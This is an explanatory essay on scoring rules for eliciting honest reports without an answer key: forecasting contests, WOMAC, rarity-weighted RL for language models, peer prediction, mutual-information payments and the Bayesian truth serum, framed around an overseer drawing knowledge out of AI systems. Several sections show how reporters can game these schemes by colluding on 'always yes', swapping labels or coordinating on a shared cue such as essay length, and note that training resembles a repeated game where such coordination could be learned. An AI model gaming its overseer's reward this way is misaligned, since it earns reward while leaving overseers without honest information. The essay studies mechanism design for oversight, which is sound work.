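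We can use the growth example to calculate the size of the effect, assuming that the common information and each private signal have a typical (root-mean-square) error of one percentage point and that the crowd is very large.

| Forecasters | Reports | Typical error of one forecast | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have private signals | Honest | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Have private signals | Exaggerated, as in the contest | 0.73 | 0.38 |
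| Have no private signals | Honest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Have no private signals | Scattered at random | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Exaggeration makes each informed forecast slightly worse but the average about a quarter better. Uninformed forecasters who scatter their forecasts make each one much worse without improving the average, and in a small crowd they would make the average worse too. The defence of contests therefore works only if forecasters have signals to exaggerate and the overseer averages many reports. An overseer who relies on one model gets the errors in the third column with no benefit from averaging.

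Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that an overseer who knows the rule forecasters follow can also undo their exaggeration. The overseer can infer from a contest forecast of 3.24% that the private signal was 4%, and so that an honest forecast would be 3%, but can't recover any information from a random report.

People may not exaggerate as the theory predicts. Peker asked participants to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. Everyone saw the same ten sample tosses, and those playing experts each saw ten more. Experts in small winner-take-all contests did not exaggerate significantly, but the theory does predict a weaker incentive to exaggerate in small groups, where ties are less likely.

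Peker instead proposes rewarding everyone for the accuracy of the group's average. Suppose a group has one expert and four others who know only the shared tosses. The shared tosses are 50% heads, and the expert's own tosses are 60% heads. The best estimate from all the tosses is 55%, but the others will say 50%, so the expert should say 75% to bring the average to 55%. Experts given this incentive did exaggerate on average. Unlike a contest, this scheme gives people without a private signal no reason to add random noise to their estimates, because noise makes the group's average less accurate.

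### Scoring forecasters against their best peers

Contest designers have tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate while keeping a single prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) presents two designs that make honesty the best strategy, and one also picks the best forecaster almost surely as the number of events grows. Such designs choose the winner partly at random, so the greater chance of a lucky high score from exaggerating no longer makes up for the lower expected score. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), no significant competition has adopted them, partly because of that randomness.

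WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", aims to reduce luck instead. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a good forecaster who said 6% scores badly, and someone who guessed 60% looks skilled. WOMAC therefore replaces the outcome with an estimate of what a well-informed forecaster should have said. To score one person on one question, it

1. sets aside that person's forecasts and that question's outcome,
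2. uses outcomes on the other questions to find the most accurate of the remaining forecasters,
3. averages those forecasters' answers to the question, and
4. measures the squared distance between the person's forecast and this average.

The lowest total wins. In tests, averaging roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked best.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when a contest scores forecasters against the true probabilities, under certain assumptions about the forecasters' beliefs. They do not prove it for WOMAC, which has only an estimate of those probabilities. The leading case covered by their proof also assumes that forecasters start with no common information about the answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen had already found that contestants report honestly in that case, because the incentive to misreport is an incentive to move away from the common information.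 An overseer and models trained on much the same text share a lot of information, so the proof offers little assurance for them.

The evidence that WOMAC ranks forecasters accurately is better. Srinivasan and colleagues used forecasts from a 2023 contest run by Astral Codex Ten (1,683 people, 50 questions) and from a US government forecasting programme (304 people, 58 questions). They repeatedly scored people on 5 to 40 questions and compared the scores with accuracy on ten others. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted that accuracy better than ordinary squared errors did. Because the forecasts had already been made, the test could not show whether WOMAC would have changed how people reported.

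WOMAC has a further drawback for an overseer seeking hidden knowledge, because it discourages forecasters from reporting what only they know as much as it discourages baseless dissent. Suppose the best peers put an event at 30%, one forecaster reports 90% based on a document that only they have seen and that justifies the figure, and the event happens. Scoring against the outcome gives the informed forecaster a penalty of 0.01 and someone who said 30% a penalty of 0.49. Scoring against the peers, as WOMAC does, gives the informed forecaster a penalty of 0.36 and the other forecaster none.

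### Rare but correct answers from language models

Some recent methods for training language models also give extra reward for unusual answers. They build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO can leave a model repeating the solutions it already produced most often. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs.

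Their remedy ranks the proofs in a group by how probable the model finds them. A correct proof receives a reward of about 0.75 if it is the most probable in the group and almost 1 if it is the least. The proof checker Lean checks each proof, and an incorrect one receives 0 however improbable it is. If a yes-or-no claim were rewarded similarly, with 0.75 for a correct common answer and 1 for a correct rare one, a model would expect to gain by dissenting only if it thought the rare answer more than 43% likely to be right (0.75/1.75). A model that thought the common answer 80% likely to be right would expect a reward of 0.60 for giving it and 0.20 for dissenting.

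In one pass through 9,600 problems, the original model solved 7,707, the version trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version trained with the new reward solved 8,065.

That version also took more training steps on each batch and kept the model closer to its starting point. With those two changes and no reward for rarity, the model solved 8,008 problems, so the rarity reward itself accounted for a gain of 57.

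In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward unusual ways of solving problems. A second language model groups the attempts at a problem by overall strategy, and the method divides each attempt's training signal by the number of attempts in its group (or by a power of that number). For example, suppose that out of eight attempts at an equation, four solve it with the quadratic formula, one solves it by factoring and three fail. Dividing by the number itself gives the factoring solution a signal of +0.77 and each of the other correct ones +0.19. A failed attempt with a strategy of its own gets −1.29, while two that share a strategy get −0.65 each. Rarity therefore increases the penalty for a wrong answer as well as the reward for a right one.

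On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary training and 0.160 with the rarity weighting. The score is the share of problems solved at least once, averaged over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts. In a comparison on 20 hard problems, the trained model found more of the known human methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16.

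In both methods, the correctness check determines whether training encourages an answer, and rarity affects only how strongly. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which describes training models to draw random samples that follow a stated distribution, reports that rewarding diversity alone, without reference to a correct target, made their sampling worse than no training.

When there is no answer key, a designer can treat the majority answer as correct and reward novelty only within the majority and minority groups. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) give attempts that reach the group's most common answer a reward between 0.5 and 1, and all other attempts a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, more distinctive reasoning gets a higher reward. Compared with rewarding only agreement with the majority, their full method raised accuracy by an average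 of 5.3 percentage points on a single attempt and 11.8 points when one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough. Removing the novelty reward lowered single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems by 2.9 or 6.9 points, depending on the training problems.

This design gives a model no reason to disagree for the sake of it, but a correct minority answer always earns less than a wrong majority one. Zhou and colleagues find that when the majority is wrong, the design preserves correct answers better than majority voting alone, so later rounds of training have a better chance of recovering them.

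## How peer prediction scores reports against one another

When no answer key exists and no later event will settle a question, an overseer can compare a report only with other reports. Peer prediction bases rewards on that comparison. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, devised the method for people who review products, academic papers and grant proposals. They give several reasons why an overseer may be unable to check reports against the truth. A product's quality may have no objective measure, or the measure may be something only its owners know, such as how often it breaks down. Other outcomes arrive too late to motivate anyone, or depend on the rating itself. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a student can guarantee that a negative rating matches the outcome.

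### Scoring the prediction a report implies

The simplest reward, a payment for agreeing with a peer, encourages people to hide unusual experiences. Miller and colleagues describe a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement gives her a reason to say she was satisfied too.

Peer prediction instead rewards her for helping to predict the next report. The overseer

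1. asks each rater privately what they observed,
2. picks another rater as the peer,
3. uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible peer report is, given the first rater's report, and
4. scores those probabilities against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule.

The rater never has to state a probability. If she expects the peer to be honest, an honest report leads the overseer to the probabilities she would have worked out herself, and those probabilities earn the highest average score under a proper scoring rule. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore an equilibrium.

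In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of raters and a bad one 45%. A displeased rater lowers her opinion of the product but still thinks the next rater has a 54% chance of being pleased, so a reward for agreement would lead her to say she was pleased. Under the log score, if she falsely says she was pleased, the overseer predicts a 71% chance that the next rater will be pleased. That is higher than her own estimate, and her expected score is −0.75. If she reports honestly, the overseer predicts 54% and her expected score rises to −0.69.

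Peer prediction works only if different observations lead to different predictions about the peer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using language-model agents for research in economic theory, reports a scheme for rewarding honest grading that did not meet this condition. The scheme, produced by one of the paper's methods, scored each grader on a quantity that was independent of what that grader had seen. A grader would have done at least as well by giving the same grade every time, and the method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

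### The payment in numbers

The overseer can also subtract a baseline, which here is the score that the prior probabilities would have earned without the report. This gives the formula that Qiu and colleagues adapted to language models:

ln P(peer's report | own report) − ln P(peer's report)

Subtracting a fixed baseline does not change the incentive to be honest. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that when both participants are honest, the expected payment equals the mutual information between their signals. If x is one participant's signal and y is the peer's, the payment is ln[P(y|x)/P(y)], and averaging this over all pairs of signals gives the standard formula for mutual information.

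Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two participants each have an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so honest reports agree 68% of the time. Without a participant's report, the overseer would assign a 50% probability to each answer the peer could give. Agreement therefore scores ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.307 nats, and disagreement scores ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.446 nats.

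| Strategy, if the peer is honest | Chance of agreement | Expected payment in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Report the signal | 68% | +0.066 |
| Always say yes, or toss a coin | 50% | −0.069 |
| Report the opposite of the signal | 32% | −0.205 |

With an honest peer, then, a participant lowers their expected payment by disagreeing without evidence. The payments can also motivate participants to obtain a signal in the first place. Miller and colleagues point out that multiplying every payment by the same factor makes a signal more valuable while keeping honesty optimal. In this example, a signal raises the expected payment by 0.136 nats compared with guessing. If obtaining it costs a participant $1, the overseer has to pay more than about $7.40 per nat to make the effort worthwhile.

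An honest report receives a low score because the peer is an unreliable check. If the overseer could score the same report against the truth, the report would receive 0.193 nats on average, nearly three times as much.

Agreement on a surprising answer scores higher than agreement on an expected one. In the earlier example, claims have a prior probability of 0.80 and each participant reads a separate document that is right nine times in ten. Two participants who both answer "true" score 0.17 nats each, two who both answer "false" score 0.92, and two who disagree score −0.76. A participant whose document points to "false" has an expected score of 0.34 for answering "false" and −0.44 for answering "true". But if the peer has read nothing and always repeats the common belief, an honest "false" always scores −0.76. The method can therefore draw out knowledge that the overseer lacks only when the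 peers have some of it too.

### When participants know more than their signal

To compute these payments, the overseer must know the prior and the reliability of the signals, and the participants must agree with those figures. This is unlikely in most real applications, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes.

Participants can gain by misreporting when their prior differs from the one the overseer assumes. In the example of two participants who are each right 80% of the time, suppose the overseer assumes even odds, but one participant has private reasons to think the claim 95% likely to be true. If that participant then receives a signal that the claim is false, they still think it 83% likely to be true, and expect the peer to say yes with a probability of 70%. Their expected payment is −0.217 for reporting the signal honestly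 and +0.078 for saying yes, which suppresses the contrary evidence. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, and letting raters who disagree with that estimate report their own prior before they see the product.

A rater may also know something about the peer. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an economist on a review panel knows enough computer science to guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the overseer asks only for her own opinion, she may shift it toward theirs, because that better predicts their reports. Miller and colleagues compare her to a "yes man", an employee who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. They suggest asking for separate reports on each aspect, such as how the proposal looks to each discipline, so that she can report what she knows about her colleagues without shifting her own opinion.

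### Always saying yes

Honest reporting is one equilibrium under this scoring rule, but there are others. If the peer always says "yes", a participant who also always says "yes" scores 0.307 nats per question, more than four times the score for honest reporting. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because a "no" would score −0.446 nats. They can do this without looking at any evidence, so the overseer learns nothing from their answers.

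The baseline is wrong because the overseer gives the peer's "yes" a prior probability of 50%, although the peer was certain to say it. With the correct figure of 100%, the payment would be ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. But as Kong and Schoenebeck point out, the overseer doesn't know which strategy the participants are using, so it can't correct the figure from a single question. The Bayesian truth serum avoids this problem by asking participants to predict one another's answers.

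Miller and colleagues recognised that raters might collude, so they suggested choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in and charging each rater the score that another rater earned. The charges make all payments sum to zero, so the raters as a group can't profit from colluding. In the example, participants would average zero whether they reported honestly or always said yes. Colluding would no longer earn more than honesty, but it would still take less work.

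### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

An overseer who asks many questions can see from the answers which strategy participants are using. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use this to design payments for workers who label images or grade assignments. Each worker chooses how much effort to put in, and one who puts in none does no better than guessing.

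Their payment gives a worker 1 for agreeing with a peer on a question and 0 for disagreeing, then subtracts the agreement to be expected from their answers to other questions:

reward = agreement − [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

Here a is the worker's share of yes answers on one set of other questions, and b is the peer's share on a different set. Two workers who always say yes agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. In the example with even odds and 80% accuracy, honest workers agree 68% of the time against an expected 50%, and earn 0.18 on average.

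The subtraction matters more when one answer is common. Suppose 90% of images are acceptable and careful workers judge each image correctly 80% of the time. Careful workers agree with each other on 68% of images, while workers who approve everything without looking agree on all of them, so a reward for agreement alone favours not looking. Careful workers approve 74% of images, so they would agree by chance at a rate of 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, they earn 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065 per image, and workers who approve everything earn zero.

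Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no worker earns more in any other equilibrium. This holds even if workers differ in ability and vary their strategy from question to question. If each question also has some chance, however small, of having a trusted worker who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium. The overseer doesn't need to know who the trusted workers are.

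The proof covers yes-or-no questions on which every worker who makes an effort is right at least half the time. It also requires that workers can't tell the questions apart in advance. If they could, two workers could agree to say yes to odd-numbered questions and no to even-numbered ones. They would match every time while their expected agreement stayed at 50%, so each would earn 0.50, far more than they would earn by answering honestly. Giving each worker the questions in a separate random order prevents this.

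### Why garbling a report cannot raise its information

Kong and Schoenebeck explain why such repairs work and extend them to questions with more than two answers. They treat any strategy, whether lying, guessing or following a fixed rule, as a way of processing a signal into a report. Processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with someone else's report, by a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. So if the overseer pays each participant the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, no strategy can earn more than honesty, whatever the peer does.

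For example, suppose one of the two participants with 80% accuracy reverses a random quarter of their answers. Their accuracy falls to 65%, their agreement with an honest peer falls from 68% to 59%, and the mutual information falls from 0.066 nats to 0.016. If they reverse a random half of their answers, the mutual information falls to zero. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the peer's payment falls too.

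The overseer can estimate mutual information by counting how often each pair of answers occurs across many questions. These counts reflect the strategies that participants use, so if two participants always say yes, their answers have no mutual information and they earn nothing.

Kong and Schoenebeck's proof assumes an unlimited number of questions, and small samples can make unrelated answers look related. With only two questions, two participants who toss coins have a 25% chance of each giving one yes and one no. Their answers then look perfectly related, because they either match on both questions or differ on both. Across all outcomes, the coin-tossers' estimated mutual information averages 0.173 nats, against 0.196 for the honest pair, so the effort of answering honestly adds little to the reward.

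Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment doesn't have this bias, because it estimates the expected agreement from separate questions. Kong and Schoenebeck show that the payment still fits the same scheme. When both participants are honest, the expected payment is half the sum of the gaps between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur if the reports were unrelated. In the example, the frequency of each of the four possible pairs differs by 0.09 from the 0.25 expected by chance. These gaps add up to 0.36, so the expected payment is 0.18.

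### Swapping yes and no

Counting pairs of answers removes the reward for saying nothing, but participants can still reverse their answers without losing information. The table shows each participant's average payment in the example. The last two columns are based on many questions.

| Strategies | Peer-prediction payment (nats) | Agreement minus chance | Mutual information of the reports (nats) |
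|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | +0.066 | +0.18 | 0.066 |
| One honest, one always says yes | −0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| One honest, one swaps yes and no | −0.205 | −0.18 | 0.066 |
| Both always say yes | +0.307 | 0 | 0 |
| Both swap yes and no | +0.066 | +0.18 | 0.066 |

If both participants swap yes and no in every answer, all three payments are the same as for honesty. The mutual information payment doesn't even penalise a participant who swaps alone, because someone who knows about the swap can recover every signal, but an overseer who takes the answers at face value would be misled.

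Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no clever choice of payment can fix this. If an overseer knows nothing about the prior, no truthful scheme can always pay honesty strictly more than a consistent relabelling of the answers. Consider one set of claims that are 80% true and another that are 80% false, with equally reliable signals. Honest reports about the first set look just like swapped reports about the second, so they must earn the same. Honest reports about the second set likewise earn the same as swapped reports about the first. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping on both sets, then

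honest on the first > swapped on the first = honest on the second > swapped on the second = honest on the first

and honesty on the first set would have to pay more than itself.

Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabelling as a minor threat because it is unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as honesty. An overseer with a little outside knowledge can also rule it out. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) requires the overseer to know only whether more than half of the claims are true. If 80% are true and signals are right nine times in ten, honest participants answer "true" 74% of the time, while participants who swap their answers say "true" 26% of the time. An overseer who knows that most claims are true can therefore tell honest reports from swapped ones.

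Liu and colleagues then use peers' reports to estimate the score a forecast would have received against the truth. Suppose a peer is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. When the peer says yes, the overseer can give a forecast 4/3 of the score it would earn if the claim were true, minus 1/3 of the score it would earn if the claim were false. When the peer says no, the overseer swaps the two scores. If the claim is true, the average is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 times the score for a true claim, and the terms for a false claim cancel. The peer's mistakes add noise to the score but do not bias it. With enough participants and questions, honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do.

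On 14 sets of human forecasts, these scores tracked forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer-prediction methods did. Like the tests of WOMAC, this result doesn't show how people would respond to being paid based on their scores.

### Agreement on something other than the truth

Liu and colleagues also assume that participants' signals are independent once the truth is known. Otherwise, participants could coordinate on other information they share, and Liu and colleagues note that no scheme without access to the truth could then guarantee honest forecasts.

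Suppose, for example, that half the essays in a set are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Two graders who read carefully are each right 80% of the time, while two who pass every long essay and fail every short one always agree.

| Both graders judge by | Agreement | Agreement minus chance | Mutual information of the grades (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 68% | 0.18 | 0.066 |
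| Length | 100% | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Grading by length earns more under both payments, takes less effort and gives the overseer no information about quality. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what participants can gain by processing their own signal but doesn't limit what they can gain by switching to a different signal that they share. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof excludes this case by assuming that a worker who makes no effort is only guessing.

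Correlated errors have the same effect without any strategy, as when graders sincerely share a mistaken idea of what makes a good essay.

### What people do in the laboratory

Miller and colleagues expected raters to settle on the honest equilibrium, because raters often can't communicate and many would rather tell the truth. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this with an online game, which about 2,000 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk played after a tutorial and a quiz on the rules.

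In the game, children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. Both types give out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's make up 20% of the sweets in the first and 70% in the second. Each child secretly receives one sweet at random. A clown then asks each child which kind it was and pays them according to everyone's answers. The instructions made clear that players could claim either kind. Groups of three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, could see a summary of the others' past claims, and could not otherwise communicate. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

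Gao and colleagues tested four payment rules of a type developed by Jurca and Faltings. Miller and colleagues' method is a special case of this type. Three players can always earn more by all giving the same answer than by reporting honestly. With four players, a payment that depends on all the other players' reports can make giving the same answer unprofitable.

| Payment rule | Games | Average payment if all are honest | Payment if all give the same answer | Result by the end |
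|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Favours M&M's | 103 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games settled on M&M's, at most 5% on honesty |
| 2. Treats both alike | 104 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% settled on gummy bears, under 4% on honesty |
| 3. Makes identical answers unstable | 103 | $0.90 | $0.80 | None settled on honesty |
| 4. Makes identical answers unprofitable | 103 | $0.50 | $0.15 | None settled on honesty |

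Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Under the second, neither answer paid more, but players settled on gummy bears, which made up 55% of the sweets overall. In a survey afterwards, players said they chose gummy bears deliberately once they saw that others were more likely to receive them.

The third and fourth rules mostly stopped players from all giving the same answer, but only 20% of players under the third rule and 16% under the fourth were honest throughout the game. More than half the players under the third rule used a strategy close to random, perhaps because the payments were hard to understand. Under the fourth rule, players earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they could have expected if everyone had been honest, so some of their dishonesty may have been profitable.

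For comparison, Gao and colleagues had 411 people play alone for $0.90 per round, whatever they claimed. Two-thirds reported honestly in every round. The peer-prediction payments therefore made people less honest than they were with no incentive.

Players in the experiment could coordinate easily because they stayed with the same partners and saw what each combination of claims would pay. They also already knew which sweet they had, so reporting it honestly took no effort. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do better when finding the honest answer takes much more work than coordinating. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* makes the same criticism and adds that a fixed payment gives people no reason to do that work. The comparison with fixed pay is therefore less discouraging than it looks for an overseer who wants AI systems to reason carefully or look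 for evidence. The coordination remains a concern, however, because a repeated game resembles training, in which a system can learn from many rounds of rewards.

Gao and colleagues did not test a payment that subtracts chance agreement. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, honest players in this game would average 0.125 per round and players who always claimed M&M's would average zero, but these averages don't show whether people would learn to report honestly. A 2020 study by Mandal and colleagues combined a related payment with ordinary proper scoring in a forecasting experiment on Mechanical Turk. According to the review, the study provides little evidence on this question. Participants' forecasts were on average worse than random guessing, and their "peers" were averaged forecasts from an earlier tournament that had rewarded accuracy, so participants had no one to coordinate with.

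## How the Bayesian truth serum pays for surprisingly common answers

Original peer prediction uses a prior as its baseline, but the overseer often doesn't know that prior. The Bayesian truth serum gets the baseline from the respondents. Drazen Prelec of MIT introduced it in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) for survey questions about opinions, tastes and private behaviour, which have no answer key. Each respondent picks one answer from a list and predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer.

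The answer earns an *information score* of

ln(x/y)

where x is the share of respondents who gave that answer and y is the average share they predicted for it. The average is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the predictions. An answer scores above zero when it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

The prediction earns a separate *prediction score*:

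Σ xₖ ln(pₖ/xₖ)

Here pₖ is the share the respondent predicted for answer k, and xₖ is the actual share. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less. Because the prediction score is a form of the log score, respondents do best by predicting honestly. The total score is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight that the overseer chooses.

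An overseer who doesn't know the prior can't drop the second question. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, prove that no payment based on answers alone makes honesty an equilibrium for every possible prior. Two people can start from different priors, observe different things and end up with the same expectations about their peers. Any such payment then gives both the same reason to report the same answer, so honesty can't be strictly best for both.

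### A coin that may have two heads

Prelec's example is a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Each respondent privately sees one toss, reports heads or tails, and predicts the share of each report. Someone who sees tails knows the coin is fair and predicts that 1/2 of the reports will be tails. Someone who sees heads thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that the coin is fair, because a two-headed coin lands heads twice as often. They therefore predict that 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the reports will be tails.

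If the coin is fair and many people respond, half of them see tails. The geometric mean of their predictions for tails is √(1/2 × 1/6) = 0.289, so tails scores ln(0.5/0.289) = +0.55. The geometric mean for heads is √(1/2 × 5/6) = 0.645, so heads scores ln(0.5/0.645) = −0.26. If the coin is two-headed, everyone reports heads and predicts that 5/6 of people will, so heads scores ln(1/0.833) = +0.18.

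| Coin | Respondent saw | Information score | Prediction score | Total with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Tails | +0.55 | 0 | +0.55 |
| Fair | Heads | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
| Two-headed | Heads | +0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |

Reporting tails earns the highest score in the table, but someone who saw heads would lower their expected score by doing so. Suppose there are 1,000 respondents. The coin is two-headed with probability 2/3, and the liar is then the only person to report tails. The share of tails is 0.1% against a predicted 16.7%, so the lie scores −5.12. The coin is fair with probability 1/3, and the lie then scores +0.55. The expected information score for lying is therefore about −3.2, compared with +0.04 for reporting heads.

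### Prelec's three theorems

Prelec proved that

1. if everyone else answers and predicts honestly, a respondent maximises their expected score by doing the same,
2. expected information scores in equilibrium are never negative, and no other equilibrium gives respondents higher ones than honesty does, and
3. when α = 1, the scores of all respondents sum to zero, and each respondent's total is the log of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of answers, plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

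The second theorem deals with participants who always say yes. If all the respondents agree to report heads whatever they see, they will also predict 100% heads, and their information score is ln(1/1) = 0. In the coin example, honest respondents have an average information score of +0.165 before the results of the tosses are known. With α = 1, their prediction scores cancel this gain exactly, so an overseer who wants honest groups to earn more than colluding ones has to choose a smaller α. With α = 0.5, honest respondents average +0.08 in total and colluders still earn zero.

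The third theorem can be checked against the table. When the coin is fair, people who saw tails gave a fair coin a probability of 1, and people who saw heads gave it 1/3. Their log scores differ by ln 3 = 1.10, as do their total scores of +0.55 and −0.55. The total is a respondent's log score minus the average log score. Metaculus's Peer score has the same form, but here the overseer never has to find out which coin it was.

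*Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a scheme makes honesty an equilibrium for any prior, and its scores depend only on the probabilities respondents gave to the true state, then under some further technical conditions those scores must be logarithmic. The paper also finds that the serum's only strict equilibria are honesty and a consistent relabelling of it, as when everyone swaps heads and tails in both their answers and their predictions.

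All this depends on three assumptions, which Prelec (2019) restates in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*. The sample must be so large that no single respondent affects the shares. Everyone must start from a common prior about how the answers will be distributed. And two people must draw the same inference about everyone else if and only if they give the same answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubt that real surveys satisfy these assumptions. They point out that like-minded people make quite different predictions, and that few people have beliefs about a population that their own opinion hasn't shaped.

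### Minority answers and rare answers

The serum doesn't penalise people for being in a minority, or even for knowing that they are. Weaver and Prelec give the example of asking people whether they have ever exaggerated the deductions on a tax return. Those who have done so tend to think the practice is more common than other people do. They should therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, because it includes other people's lower estimates, and so expect their own answer to be surprisingly common.

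Suppose people who have exaggerated estimate that 30% of respondents have, while the others estimate 10%.

| Respondent | "Yes" scores, if their own estimate is right | "No" scores, if their own estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| Has exaggerated (estimates 30%) | +0.77 | −0.18 |
| Has not (estimates 10%) | −0.11 | +0.03 |

Both do best by telling the truth, although the first group believes it is outnumbered by more than two to one.

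The argument depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who agreed expected more of their fellow students to agree than those who refused did. This is what a rational person would infer from a sample of one, although psychologists first treated it as a bias and named it the "false consensus" effect.

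A rare answer scores above zero only if it is more common than respondents predicted. If 5% of respondents give an answer and everyone predicted 5%, it scores ln(0.05/0.05) = 0, and if everyone predicted 10%, it scores −0.69. But the score doesn't depend on why an answer is more common than predicted. Suppose another 5% of respondents give the rare answer without any reason to believe it, and the average prediction stays at 5%. The answer's share rises to 10%, and everyone who gave it scores +0.69. The serum rewards this manufactured contrarianism until respondents learn to predict it. The theorems exclude this case because they assume that all respondents are honest and expect the others to be.

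The opposite problem is that the serum discourages a respondent from giving an answer they know nobody else has found. Suppose one expert among 1,000 respondents has found the right answer, knows that no one else has, and knows that the others predict a share of 1% for it. Giving that answer scores ln(0.001/0.01) = −2.30, while giving the popular answer scores +0.01. This case breaks the serum's assumptions because the expert's own answer tells them nothing about anyone else's. The serum can still draw out knowledge that a minority shares, as half the respondents do when the coin is fair.

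### Versions for small groups

In a small group, even respondents who satisfy the other assumptions may gain by lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people who each receive a "high" or "low" signal. There is a 70% chance that the world is in a state where 80% of signals are high, and a 30% chance that it is in one where 10% are. Someone with a high signal thinks there is a 76% chance that another person also has one, while someone with a low signal puts that chance at 34%.

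If the other two are honest, a person with a high signal expects a total score of −0.450 for reporting "high" and +0.298 for reporting "low". Honesty scores worse here because the small-group formula calculates each share from one remaining person's answer and smooths the result to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The share of "high" can then only be 1/3 or 2/3, and even 2/3 is less than the 76% that people with high signals predict. In a very large group, the same person would expect an information score of about +0.13 for honesty and −0.33 for lying.

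Witkowski and Parkes fix this for questions with two answers. To score Ann's answer, the overseer

1. takes Bob's prediction of how many people will say "high",
2. moves it up if Ann said "high" and down by the same amount if she said "low", and
3. uses the result as a forecast of Carol's answer, and scores it with a version of the Brier score.

Ann's report moves Bob's prediction by the distance from that prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If Bob has a low signal, he predicts a 34% chance that Carol's is high, and Ann's report of "high" raises this to 68%. If Ann had a high signal and knew Bob's prediction, she would think Carol's signal more likely to be high than he does, so raising his prediction brings it closer to what she would believe. Her expected score for this part is 0.79 if she reports her high signal and 0.66 if she lies. Honesty is an equilibrium for any group of three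 or more, and payments are never negative.

Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings extended the approach in 2013 to questions with more than two answers. As Prelec summarises it, their method penalises respondents who give the same answer but make different predictions, on the assumption that people with the same answer draw the same inference. He also lists a later scheme called choice matching, which works for finite groups, doesn't need a common prior and is easier to explain. Respondents earn money for a second task, such as the prediction, based partly on how well others who chose the same answer did at it.

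### The peer truth serum and the rarest answer

The prediction question takes effort, so Faltings and colleagues replace it with a public record of past answers. In their peer truth serum, a participant who gives answer x earns

1/R(x)

if a randomly chosen peer gives the same answer, and nothing otherwise. R(x) is the share of past reports that were x, and the overseer can multiply every payment by a constant. Agreement on a rare answer therefore pays more than agreement on a common one.

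Suppose that 10% of past reports mentioned a fault in a product and the participants use this as their prior. A participant who finds a fault raises their estimate of the probability that a peer will report one to 30%, and one who doesn't lowers it to 7.8%.

| Participant | Expected payment for reporting a fault | Expected payment for reporting no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Found a fault | 3.00 | 0.78 |
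| Found no fault | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Did not look | 1.00 | 1.00 |

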